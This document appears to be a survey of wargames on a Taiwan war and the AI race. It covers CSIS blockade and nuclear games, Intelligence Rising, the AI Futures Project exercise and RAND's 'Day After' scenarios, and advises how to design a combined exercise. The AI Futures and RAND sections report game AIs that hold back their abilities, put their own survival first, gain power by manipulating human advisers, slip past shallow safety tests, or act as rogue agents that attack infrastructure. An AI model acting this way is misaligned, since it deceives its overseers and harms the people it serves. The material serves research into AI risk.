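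In a combined exercise, this plan would leave the chip factories intact, so China could promise TSMC's foreign customers that deliveries would continue if Taiwan accepted the offer. American AI companies would then have a reason to want a quick settlement. CSIS similarly worries that during a blockade, other countries will press Taiwan to submit so that semiconductor shipments resume.

Vermilion China, which publishes analysis of China's military and politics, wrote a point-by-point rebuttal, *Struggling Through the Problem Set*. Its main objection is that a limited attack wouldn't look limited. The missiles would have to get through dense air defences and would kill civilians, and Washington could hardly tell an ultimatum from the start of an invasion. Sparing American forces would also give them time to intervene under the best conditions. Vermilion adds that aggressors have seldom regretted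 attacking too strongly at the start, that teams playing China are nothing new, and that nobody from Taiwan seems to have taken part.

CSIS's blockade runs support much of the military argument. In one fixed run, China attacked only inside the zone while the United States could strike anywhere, and China's navy was effectively destroyed within five weeks. In another, the United States stayed out. China eliminated Taiwan's air force and navy in about three weeks, and no ships in Taiwan's convoys arrived. Sparing American forces could therefore work very well for China if the United States stays out and very badly if it intervenes. Neither the Syracuse discussion nor Vermilion's reply can establish how likely the United States is to stay out.

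The historical argument is weaker. Vermilion includes imperial Japan among the aggressors that opened too cautiously, but Japan began its war with the United States by attacking Pearl Harbor, which brought in the country that defeated it. Vermilion is right that wargames routinely include teams playing China, although those teams did not get to choose whether to invade in CSIS's invasion game.

The most serious problem with reusing the Syracuse plan is that the exercise had no Taiwan team. All the participants were planning for Beijing, so nobody could refuse the terms for Taiwan. In CSIS's free-play runs, Taiwanese citizens on the Taiwan team wouldn't discuss concessions.

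### Nuclear use and nuclear threats

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added nuclear weapons to the CSIS invasion game, moved the war to 2028 and ran the game 15 times with 85 participants. The participants again played military commanders, but they could now recommend nuclear strikes or a settlement.

Mark Cancian (2024), in *Confronting Armageddon*, reports that the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons came from the prospect of losing the conventional war. In 12 runs the China team saw its invasion heading for defeat, usually between the third and fifth weeks. Many of these teams thought that defeat might bring down the Communist Party. Seven of the 12 turned to nuclear weapons, typically using between 12 and 30. In one other run an American team used them first, in the mistaken belief that it was losing. (These counts apparently leave out two runs in which China opened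 with a nuclear burst high in the atmosphere to damage electronics.)

Two American teams responded to the Chinese strikes by withdrawing and accepting a Chinese enclave on Taiwan. Another attacked China's nuclear forces, and that run also ended with a Chinese enclave. Three hit targets in Chinese cities, and all three runs ended in global nuclear war.

*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Matthew Cancian, 2025) reports that only one American team retaliated and restored the prewar situation. After China used nuclear weapons on Taiwan's army, the team used eight warheads against the Chinese troops on Taiwan. This was the best military result of any nuclear response, but it is hard to imagine chip factories operating there afterwards.

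As both Cancians warn, the share of runs that went nuclear is not an estimate of the real risk, because political leaders might hold their commanders back. The combat rules, carried over from the invasion game, also made defeat likely for most China teams whatever they did. The teams' reactions are more informative. Seven of the twelve teams in that position gambled on nuclear weapons.

Other exercises cast doubt on some of the details. In the CSIS runs, conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland did not provoke a nuclear response. But CNAS (2023) describes an exercise in which the China team responded to such strikes by using a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* starts three weeks into a war in 2030. Its organisers concluded that the American-led side might feel more pressure than China to use nuclear weapons, and that the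 two sides could avoid a large-scale exchange. But they designed the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation, so it can't show how likely such escalation is.

The CSIS nuclear game, like the invasion game, covers too short a period for a chip shortage to affect AI development much. The motive for using nuclear weapons may be more relevant to a combined exercise, which could test whether a government that expects to lose an AI race for good would also take a desperate gamble.

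A nuclear threat leaves more time than a failing invasion. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a tabletop exercise it ran with an American institute and Taiwan's Prospect Foundation. The Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Nuclear Escalation Control in a Taiwan Strait Crisis* explains that retired senior officials played Japan, the United States and Taiwan, while the organisers controlled China. The exercise therefore offers evidence about how the three partners react to nuclear threats, but not about what would lead Beijing to make them.

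The crisis began in January 2028 with power cuts and cyberattacks during Taiwan's elections. Months later, while Taiwan's president was in the United States, China announced military drills that amounted to a blockade and put a radar on an uninhabited Taiwanese islet. It then sent missile submarines to sea and moved mobile missiles. A Chinese commander declared that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first didn't apply to "internal conflicts".

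Nobody used a nuclear weapon, but the threats pushed the partners towards steps they had avoided earlier. Taiwan asked for American nuclear protection and said it would declare independence if China attacked it with nuclear weapons. Japan decided to allow American nuclear weapons on its soil, but the American team didn't take up the offer.

The drills in the exercise blocked the approaches to Taoyuan, Taiwan's main international airport. If finished chips leave by air, as CSIS assumes, China could have stopped most chip exports without attacking a factory, although chips played no part in the exercise. The American team had also begun to restrict high-tech exports to China. An organiser could add AI companies to this scenario with few other changes.

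### The crises compared

The table compares these crises for someone adding an AI race to a wargame. CSIS's rules support the entries on blockade. The other entries about factories are inferences, because those exercises had no rule for chip production. The durations of a quarantine and a limited attack are also inferences.

| Crisis | Duration | State of the chip factories | Decisions about AI that remain open |
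|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Three or four weeks of heavy fighting, or about ten if Taiwan fights alone | Probably without power within days, and damaged if the fighting comes close | Who gets the chips already installed abroad, and whether the military comes first |
| Quarantine | Weeks to months | Working, as long as enough fuel arrives and aircraft can fly | Whether Washington relaxes export controls in return for deliveries, and which companies get the chips that leave |
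| Military blockade | Months (CSIS played 20 weeks) | Working for about two months if no fuel arrives, but for much less if China bombs the grid | Whether Taiwan gives its electricity to factories or homes, and whether developers delay new models |
| Limited attack with an ultimatum | Days to weeks | Intact, and part of the bargain | Whether AI companies press for a settlement, and whether Taiwan threatens to disable the factories |
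| Nuclear threat without use | Days for the threats, after months of rising tension | Intact, though exports stop if the airspace closes | Whether the two governments agree to slow AI development, and whether they let AI advise on nuclear warnings |
| Nuclear use | Usually from the third to fifth week of a failing invasion | Lost, for planning purposes | Whether AI development continues at all, and who controls the surviving data centres |

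## Modelling the AI race: Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise

Wargames about Taiwan mostly leave out AI companies and their research. Games about the AI race follow companies and governments through months or years of AI development, but settle a war with a few dice rolls or an umpire's opinion. The two most useful to a designer are Intelligence Rising, which academics began developing in Oxford and Cambridge, and the AI Futures Project's exercise. Players in both have had to deal with Taiwan's chips, though neither game appears to have a Taiwan team.

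### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising started as open role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with between three and 70 participants. Players could choose their own roles and attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. As a rule of thumb, the designers told players that about one action in ten should be something they thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance of doing.

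That freedom made it hard to find patterns across games. The designers then fixed the roles and wrote rules for research. The game now has five versions, including an online game and an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* project page from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Intelligence Rising that facilitators used from 2020 to 2024. It usually has four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. More recent games have included OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A full game takes four to five hours.

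Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out all the results together. A team makes two kinds of decision:

- It may take two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words. An action could be a new law, a treaty, a cyberattack or a blockade. The limit means that a government that spends both actions on winning an election has none left for AI.
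- It also divides its research capacity among AI projects. In the 2020 rules, capacity came in units of "talent", and a team rolled one die for each unit it put into a project. The later rules use a single score for researchers, data and computing power.

A technology tree sets the order in which teams can make discoveries. The later version has two branches, one for language and understanding the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Reaching a new level unlocks products and capabilities, such as autonomous weapons or software that finds security flaws. It can also create "concerns", harmful side effects that reduce a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. Stability starts at seven out of ten and can fall to two or three by the fourth turn.

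The highest technology on the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals on its own, or a broad collection of AI services. A team that deploys either one must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but the team usually still has to roll.

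Four more scores represent a team's budget, influence ("soft power"), military strength ("hard power") and cyber strength. The facilitator uses them to decide the outcomes of policy actions.

Teams can keep their research and their policy actions secret. Suppose Alphabet announces a safety programme with Microsoft while secretly putting most of its researchers on the next level of the tree, and China's government secretly hacks Alphabet. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber strength, rolls a die and privately tells the Chinese team that it has stolen the research. When the turn ends and everyone hears about the safety programme, China is the only other team that knows how close Alphabet is to a breakthrough.

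### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, each listed the patterns they remembered and then grouped them in a discussion. They had written records for only 17 of the games, so the study tends to give frequencies in phrases such as "quite a few games", and its findings are experienced observers' impressions rather than counts.

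Races between companies almost always formed when research was public. Governments often joined in by funding or buying from their own companies, and in a large minority of games the two states competed directly. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

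Often more than one team finished on the last turn, which made a good ending less likely. Each team rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system prevents a good ending. If every system had a 70 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 70 percent with one system, 49 percent with two and 34 percent with three.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Agreements also weakened when the American presidency changed hands, which the rules decide with a die roll every four years. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

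The better endings generally came from games in which states worked together or paused before reaching the top of the technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic.

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government allied with one of its own companies, and it used cyberattacks, conventional forces or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. China sometimes attacked because two American companies were racing each other and ignoring safety. The facilitators write that military conflict never improved the outcome. It reduced computing capacity, deprived the teams of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry.

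These attacks are the most relevant result for anyone adding a war to an AI race. The motive is plausible, since a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent advantage next month has little reason to wait. But the games probably exaggerate how often a government would act on it. Players on the last turn know the session is about to end, so they will never have to govern a country after the war they start. An organiser could reduce this problem by not telling players which turn is the last. Military strength is also one of the game's official ways to win, which gives players another reason to attack.

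The facilitators concluded that a peaceful ending often requires an advance agreement that whoever develops the technology first will let rival states keep their independence. They see Taiwan as one obstacle, because China would have to guarantee other states' autonomy while maintaining its claim to the island. They don't know whether the dangers of AI would make that dispute easier to settle.

### Taiwan in the 43 games

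The facilitators listed Taiwan among the game's recurring features. Military force seldom played a major part before the final turns, and when it did, the reason was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. The facilitators considered these episodes important but generally not decisive.

In a typical case, China blockades Taiwan or otherwise interrupts its chip exports, which slows the American companies' research. The United States responds, and global stability falls, although the two sides avoid a wider war. The facilitators concluded from these games that losing chip supplies tends to slow AI progress rather than stop it, and that it creates mistrust.

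They also report that in about a third of the "most recent games", China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC's factories, mainly because of computing power. This set American and other Western companies back significantly, because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. In some games China restarted production and used the chips itself.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that their games had understated the damage, because the facilitators had assumed that TSMC would start production in Arizona in 2026 or 2027. The paper's estimate was 2028, with much less capacity than in Taiwan. The Arizona factory has since opened, but its capacity is still much smaller than TSMC's in Taiwan.

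A chip shortage could have been a significant setback for the American companies and still had little influence on the outcome if their lead was large enough. Another possible explanation is that one score covered researchers, data and computing power together, so a company that lost its chip supply still had its researchers and data to keep the score up. The conclusion that a chip shortage only slows AI may therefore be due in large part to the rules. The designers later created a separate mechanism for computing power at a participant's request, and a combined exercise should use something similar.

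The figure of a third also needs care, because the study doesn't give the number of recent games and the invasions took place under rules that let China capture working factories. The invasions show that players with a shortage of chips and a strong army will think of Taiwan, but not how likely a real government is to do the same.

### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a much shorter period and has one player act for the AIs. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists roles such as the US president, China and the chief executive of a frontier AI company. The project hopes to build an online version that millions of people could play, with language models filling the other roles.

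Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with a dozen players around a conference table. One played the American president, another played a chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project ran the game, and AI progressed at the speed set out in "AI 2027", where self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027.

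The players therefore don't advance through a technology tree. The organisers decide roughly how fast AI improves, and the players respond. This makes the exercise easier to run than Intelligence Rising, but less useful for studying how a chip shortage would affect AI progress, unless the facilitator changes the schedule when chips run short.

Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI. Dice determined its values at the start, producing an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. Over the rounds, the facilitator gave the AI more abilities, including training stronger successors. Adler points out that a human player can't come up with the plans of a superintelligence.

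The draw can produce an AI with good goals, bad goals or a mixture, and the other players don't know which kind they have. In one game every AI was misaligned, meaning its goals conflicted with what people wanted, but the AIs still refused to build much more powerful successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another game, apparently from the same series, the Western AI was well-intentioned but openly held back its abilities whenever the Western teams tried to use them. The teams were horrified and took this as proof of misalignment. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

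These stories suggest that the draw can matter as much as anything a government does. An organiser comparing runs with and without a blockade should give the AIs the same goals in both.

### One run that people won and one that the AIs won

A player in two of the project's games has described how differently they ended. The account follows the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was there.

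The first game used a scenario close to one called "Plan A". The American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

The second game was called "Optimal China". This time China had the worried and competent government, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players represented groups such as the leading AI companies, the AI safety community and Europe. They acted roughly as they expected those groups to act, and the AIs won easily.

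The player's explanation is that the United States has far more bargaining power. If talks fail, an American government can carry on and probably win the race, while accepting some risk that AI takes over. China expects to lose that race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the "Plan A" game, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the deal, it has nothing comparable to offer. In "Optimal China", China could lead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, and still fail to persuade an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk.

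The AIs gained power largely by persuasion. Once they became good enough advisers, everyone who mattered needed one, and the AIs used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. The player concluded that an AI could effectively take over this way before it was superhuman in general, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

American companies failed to notice the problem. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits, while the companies' safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also wanted to follow its developer's written rules, and the players used OpenAI's published rules for this purpose. Those rules made the AI pay attention to its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it. Physical control of the computers therefore became important during a struggle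 for power inside an American company, because whoever had it could write those instructions. The same issue could easily arise in a war over Taiwan if a government took over a company's data centres.

The five largest AI groups controlled roughly 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to influential people. One company's AIs, all with essentially the same instructions, made up about 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The public had access to the most advanced AI for part of the game, but that didn't change the outcome much.

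At one point, conventionally armed missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them. Taiwan became more important because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what was left. The player added that the same could happen without missiles if somebody invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed new chips.

This seems to be the closest that any of the project's published runs comes to a combined exercise, and it shows how a war elsewhere can make Taiwan more valuable, which the invasion games miss. A government that has lost half its data centres has a stronger reason to protect or capture Taiwan's factories. But the account doesn't explain who launched the missiles, how the attack got through or what anyone did about Taiwan, so it offers an idea for a scenario but little evidence about how governments would act. One critic of the exercise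 argued that it pays too little attention to the chance that China takes the island, which would matter unless AI improved extremely fast through better software alone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the China team could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early. Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult and wanted to try the scenario again to see whether China could win. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time to build chip factories, find allies or put pressure on Washington.

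The two runs are too different to show that American leadership makes a pause succeed. The organisers changed which government was worried and competent, and the AIs' goals may well have changed too. Each scenario was run only once, so a luckier draw or a bolder China team might have reversed the result. The argument about bargaining power is more convincing than the two endings, because it depends on who is ahead in computing power, and that can be checked outside the game. China might have some bargaining power if it could threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan, but neither run answered that question.

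### Games based on similar ideas

Other groups have adapted the AI Futures Project's format. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement played a four-round version in Warsaw, with a scenario starting in January 2029. In the game, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China sped up its own chip production and arranged to buy components from the European Union. A pause in AI development soon collapsed, and by the end China was stockpiling food for a war. An earlier run of this version had also ended with the United States and China close to war.

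The rivalry dominated both runs, even though the players had come to discuss animals. But the organisers had written a starting scenario in which the two powers were already competing, and two runs from similar scenarios are weak evidence that such a race leads to war.

*The Endgame*, by D. Scott Phoenix, uses many more players than Adler's dozen. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a participant's account of an early preview in Berkeley, describes a three-round game with about 40 players, who represented AI companies, investors, the Chinese government and others. The participant found the idea extremely interesting but the game too lightweight.

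More time doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Someone who played an AI Futures game lasting more than six hours and another game lasting an hour and a half thought the shorter one taught them about as much. In both, the player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies instead of quick decisions by an overworked umpire. Adding a war would give the umpire much more to decide.

### What these games leave out of a war

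The two main games differ in ways that affect how easily an organiser could add a Taiwan conflict.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a turn | Two years | A few months |
| Speed of AI progress | Depends on the teams' research and dice | Follows a schedule from the organisers |
| AI's goals or safety | Safety roll when a team deploys the most advanced AI | Draw at the start, then a player's decisions |
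| Fighting | Military and cyber scores, dice and the facilitator's judgement | Mainly the facilitator's judgement |
| Effect of lost chips | Lower research capacity | Facilitator has to decide |

Combat is the simplest part to improve. A single score for military strength can't represent the Japanese bases or the anti-ship missiles that mattered so much in the CSIS invasion game. It may also give the impression that better AI automatically improves a country's chance of holding Taiwan, even if its ships are in another ocean. Taking combat results from a military game would avoid both problems.

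Alliances are harder to add because someone has to make each ally's decisions. Intelligence Rising has no team for Japan. The roles that players have described in the AI Futures exercise include Europe but not Japan, whose bases matter more in a war over Taiwan. A facilitator can improvise an ally's response, as Brazil's refusal to help China shows, but improvising Japan's decisions would determine much of the war's outcome without any player having argued for Japan's interests.

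Both games also move too fast for military decisions. In Intelligence Rising, China can blockade Taiwan, invade it and reopen the factories within a single turn, and the American team may get no chance to respond in between. A round of the AI Futures exercise could cover most of the 20-week blockade that CSIS played one week at a time. If players can't react to the first intercepted freighter, they can't find out whether a small response would have contained the crisis.

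Taiwan's own choices are missing. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried extra teams in the early, open games and found that actors without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had few useful actions and seldom affected the outcome. That is a reasonable basis for leaving out most countries, but not Taiwan. Although it has no leading AI company, it could ration electricity to its chip factories, favour one customer over another, ask for protection in return for deliveries or threaten to disable the factories' machines.

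Leaving Taiwan out also makes an invasion look more attractive. When China seized TSMC's factories and restarted them, nobody was there to sabotage the equipment or persuade the engineers to leave. The factories also depend on foreign suppliers for machines, spare parts and software, and those suppliers would probably stop serving them. If the factories can't run after an invasion, China can deprive its rivals of chips without gaining any itself, which is a much weaker reason to go to war. An organiser should decide before play begins whether the factories would run, and tell the China team what its advisers believe.

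## Modelling the government's decisions: RAND's "Day After" exercises

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, a dozen or so players act as the president's senior advisers, hear about a crisis involving advanced AI, and have two hours to recommend a response. They spend almost all of the exercise arguing about what is happening and what to do. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise don't leave much time for senior officials to have that argument. In Intelligence Rising, a government gets two policy actions every two years, and in the AI Futures Project's exercise, one or two people speak for the whole American executive.

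### A two-hour meeting

The exercise imitates the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies prepare advice for the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. Between 10 and 16 people take part, and each represents the interests of a department but need not imitate its head. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting.

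In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend a response. The expert then returns with more news, usually bad, and the players repeat the same steps. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis began.

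RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. This saves a lot of explanation, but the scenarios become outdated quickly. Robot Insurgency opens in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone reusing it now has to update its assumptions about AI and politics.

RAND's researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. They therefore use exploratory exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared, and the main product is a list of gaps. A notetaker records the discussion, and analysts then search the notes for the judgements that the recommendations depended on, the capabilities that players lacked, and "playbooks", meaning plans that somebody should have written beforehand.

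Players need no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat the exercise with very different groups. In October 2025 Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is about 13 players each time. By August 2026 RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gave the number of simulations as "hundreds". The after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total, so most of what players have said in the series remains unpublished.

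### Two Moonshots, turn by turn

Two Moonshots comes closest to a confrontation between the United States and China over AI. RAND ran it six times, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the discussions.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to build AGI within 12 months. (Girven describes China as announcing the programme. A designer should settle this point, because Washington can respond openly to an announcement but may have to protect the source of a secret report.)

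The players first had to judge whether 12 months was realistic. An intelligence agency may be able to confirm that China has set aside the money, but the deadline is also a technical claim about how close anyone is to AGI, which the players had no independent way to check.

They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many called for capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving AI developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The main findings don't mention a chip shortage, which a Taiwan crisis would cause.

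In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The United States may now be ahead, but the players have to take the company's word for it, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to have its own means of understanding frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted an agreed framework for working with AI companies, which would be much easier to write before a company arrived with an urgent request.

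Players disagreed most about what a country gains by reaching AGI first. They debated exactly how China could endanger the United States if it developed AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country's advantage would last.

Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up the American one, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

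These recommendations depended heavily on what each player meant by AGI. A player who imagined a system about as capable as a good office worker might see years in which to adapt, while one who imagined a system that quickly made itself superhuman might think the government had weeks. The same briefing could therefore produce opposite advice from different players, which makes it harder to compare runs.

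The organisers could tell everyone which definition of AGI to use. Alternatively, before the first briefing, each player could write down what they think AGI means and how long they expect the leader's advantage to last. This would take about ten minutes and help the organisers tell whether the crisis changed anyone's mind.

### Robot Insurgency and the question of who attacked

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

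In all four runs, players' first-turn advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help against a rogue AI.

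Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players also asked for many things that the government didn't have:

- They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them.
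- They wanted to examine the AI agents quickly and establish who had made them. Many pointed out that most of the necessary experts work for private companies.
- They wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency.
- They wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI, set up before the crisis so that both sides would be used to it.

It's worth checking who was speaking in each run. Smith and colleagues give the following breakdown:

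| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience of this kind, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. A point that came up in all four runs is therefore more convincing than one that came up once, because it occurred to a room full of officials as well as to a room made up mostly of junior analysts. The need to identify the attacker passes this test, and so does the wish for cooperation with China against a rogue AI. The need for secure communications, which players raised in one run, doesn't. (It may still be a good idea, since the rogue agents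 would probably have compromised the telephone network.)

RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs. That is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but it makes differences between groups harder to interpret.

### Pandemics, companies and European cabinets

Viral Uplift has less to do with a Taiwan conflict. It begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them. They also debated what kind of attack should trigger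 retaliation. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

RAND has also used tabletop exercises to study what people outside government could do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, June 2026) combined observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research. It concluded that companies and civil society could reduce some AI risks without waiting for governments. For instance, cloud providers could set up formal routes for reporting dangers to senior managers, and investors and insurers could make safety measures a condition of doing business.

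The combination of sources makes it hard to tell how much the exercises contributed to these conclusions. But the report is still useful for a combined exercise, because a government that wanted more computing power during a war would have to deal with cloud providers as well as AI developers.

The format also works for other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers could put pressure on the company because they had funded it, but doing so meant admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. They lost that leverage in the second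 turn, when an equally capable model appeared with few safety restrictions and weights that anyone could download.

The second turn is well designed because it removes what players relied on in the first. A Taiwan scenario could do the same by letting players count on chips already in transit, then having China close the airspace.

The European officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan would raise the same difficulty, since Beijing would describe it as law enforcement. An organiser could also use this format for Japan, with a simulated cabinet debating American access to Japanese bases instead of a facilitator improvising the answer.

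### Taiwan in the nine scenarios

The scenarios Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift don't start from a Taiwan crisis. Girven mentions "geopolitical flashpoints" among the crises in the series but doesn't name all nine scenarios, so one of the others may include Taiwan.

Of these three scenarios, Robot Insurgency comes closest to a Taiwan crisis, because players brought up the Taiwan Strait even though the attack had taken place in the United States. The report doesn't say in how many runs this happened, but it does suggest that American officials and analysts who suspect China of a major AI attack may start preparing for a war over Taiwan, even when China has done nothing there. If a rogue AI was responsible, that mobilisation could needlessly start a second crisis.

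### Adding Taiwan to Two Moonshots

An organiser could add Taiwan to Two Moonshots with one extra paragraph in the first briefing. For example, players could learn that Chinese coast guard ships have begun inspecting freighters bound for Taiwan, and that Beijing says advanced chips may leave the island only with a Chinese licence. The $200 billion programme and the company's later request would stay the same.

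The players' ideas for helping American companies would then look much weaker, because capital, electricity and classified data can't replace missing chips. To restore deliveries, Washington would have to negotiate with Beijing, offer something in exchange or send the navy. Until deliveries resumed, the players would also have to decide who could use the chips already installed in the United States. When the company asked for support in the second turn, it might be competing with the Pentagon for the same data centres.

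Each piece of news would also affect how players interpreted the other. China might be putting pressure on Taiwan to slow its rivals during the 12 months of its own programme, or the coast guard might be carrying out a plan that had nothing to do with AI. Players would probably assume a connection because both reports came in the same briefing. The organiser should decide beforehand whether there is one and give the briefer inconclusive evidence.

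A quarantine of Taiwan would make an agreement with China harder to recommend. In the original scenario, a player who fears unsafe AI can propose giving up part of the American lead. In this version, Beijing might also demand concessions over Taiwan, and the player would have to say which ones are acceptable. That would be a better test of how highly players value AI safety, because others at the table would object to the concessions.

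Interfering with China's programme would also become more dangerous. In a quiet year, a cyberattack on Chinese data centres might lead to protests and retaliation in kind, but during a quarantine Chinese commanders could take it for the start of an American intervention. Players would have to weigh that risk in a particular situation instead of discussing crisis stability in general.

The format makes it practical to test whether the extra paragraph matters. An organiser could run the original version six times and the Taiwan version six times, assigning players to groups at random. This would take 24 hours of play and about 160 players, which isn't far beyond the 119 in Viral Uplift. The organiser could then count how many groups in each set recommended an understanding with China.

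Only a large difference between the versions would be good evidence that the Taiwan paragraph had an effect. If it had none and six of the 12 groups recommended an understanding, at least five of those six would have played the same version about 8 percent of the time by chance. The notes on the groups' reasons would probably be more useful than the count.

In a two-hour meeting, American officials may well spend most of the time on Taiwan, because they have been planning for a crisis there for decades and have far less experience of deciding what to do about AGI. The facilitator should reserve part of each turn for the AI programme, and the organisers should record how much time each subject gets.

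### One government, and no one to answer it

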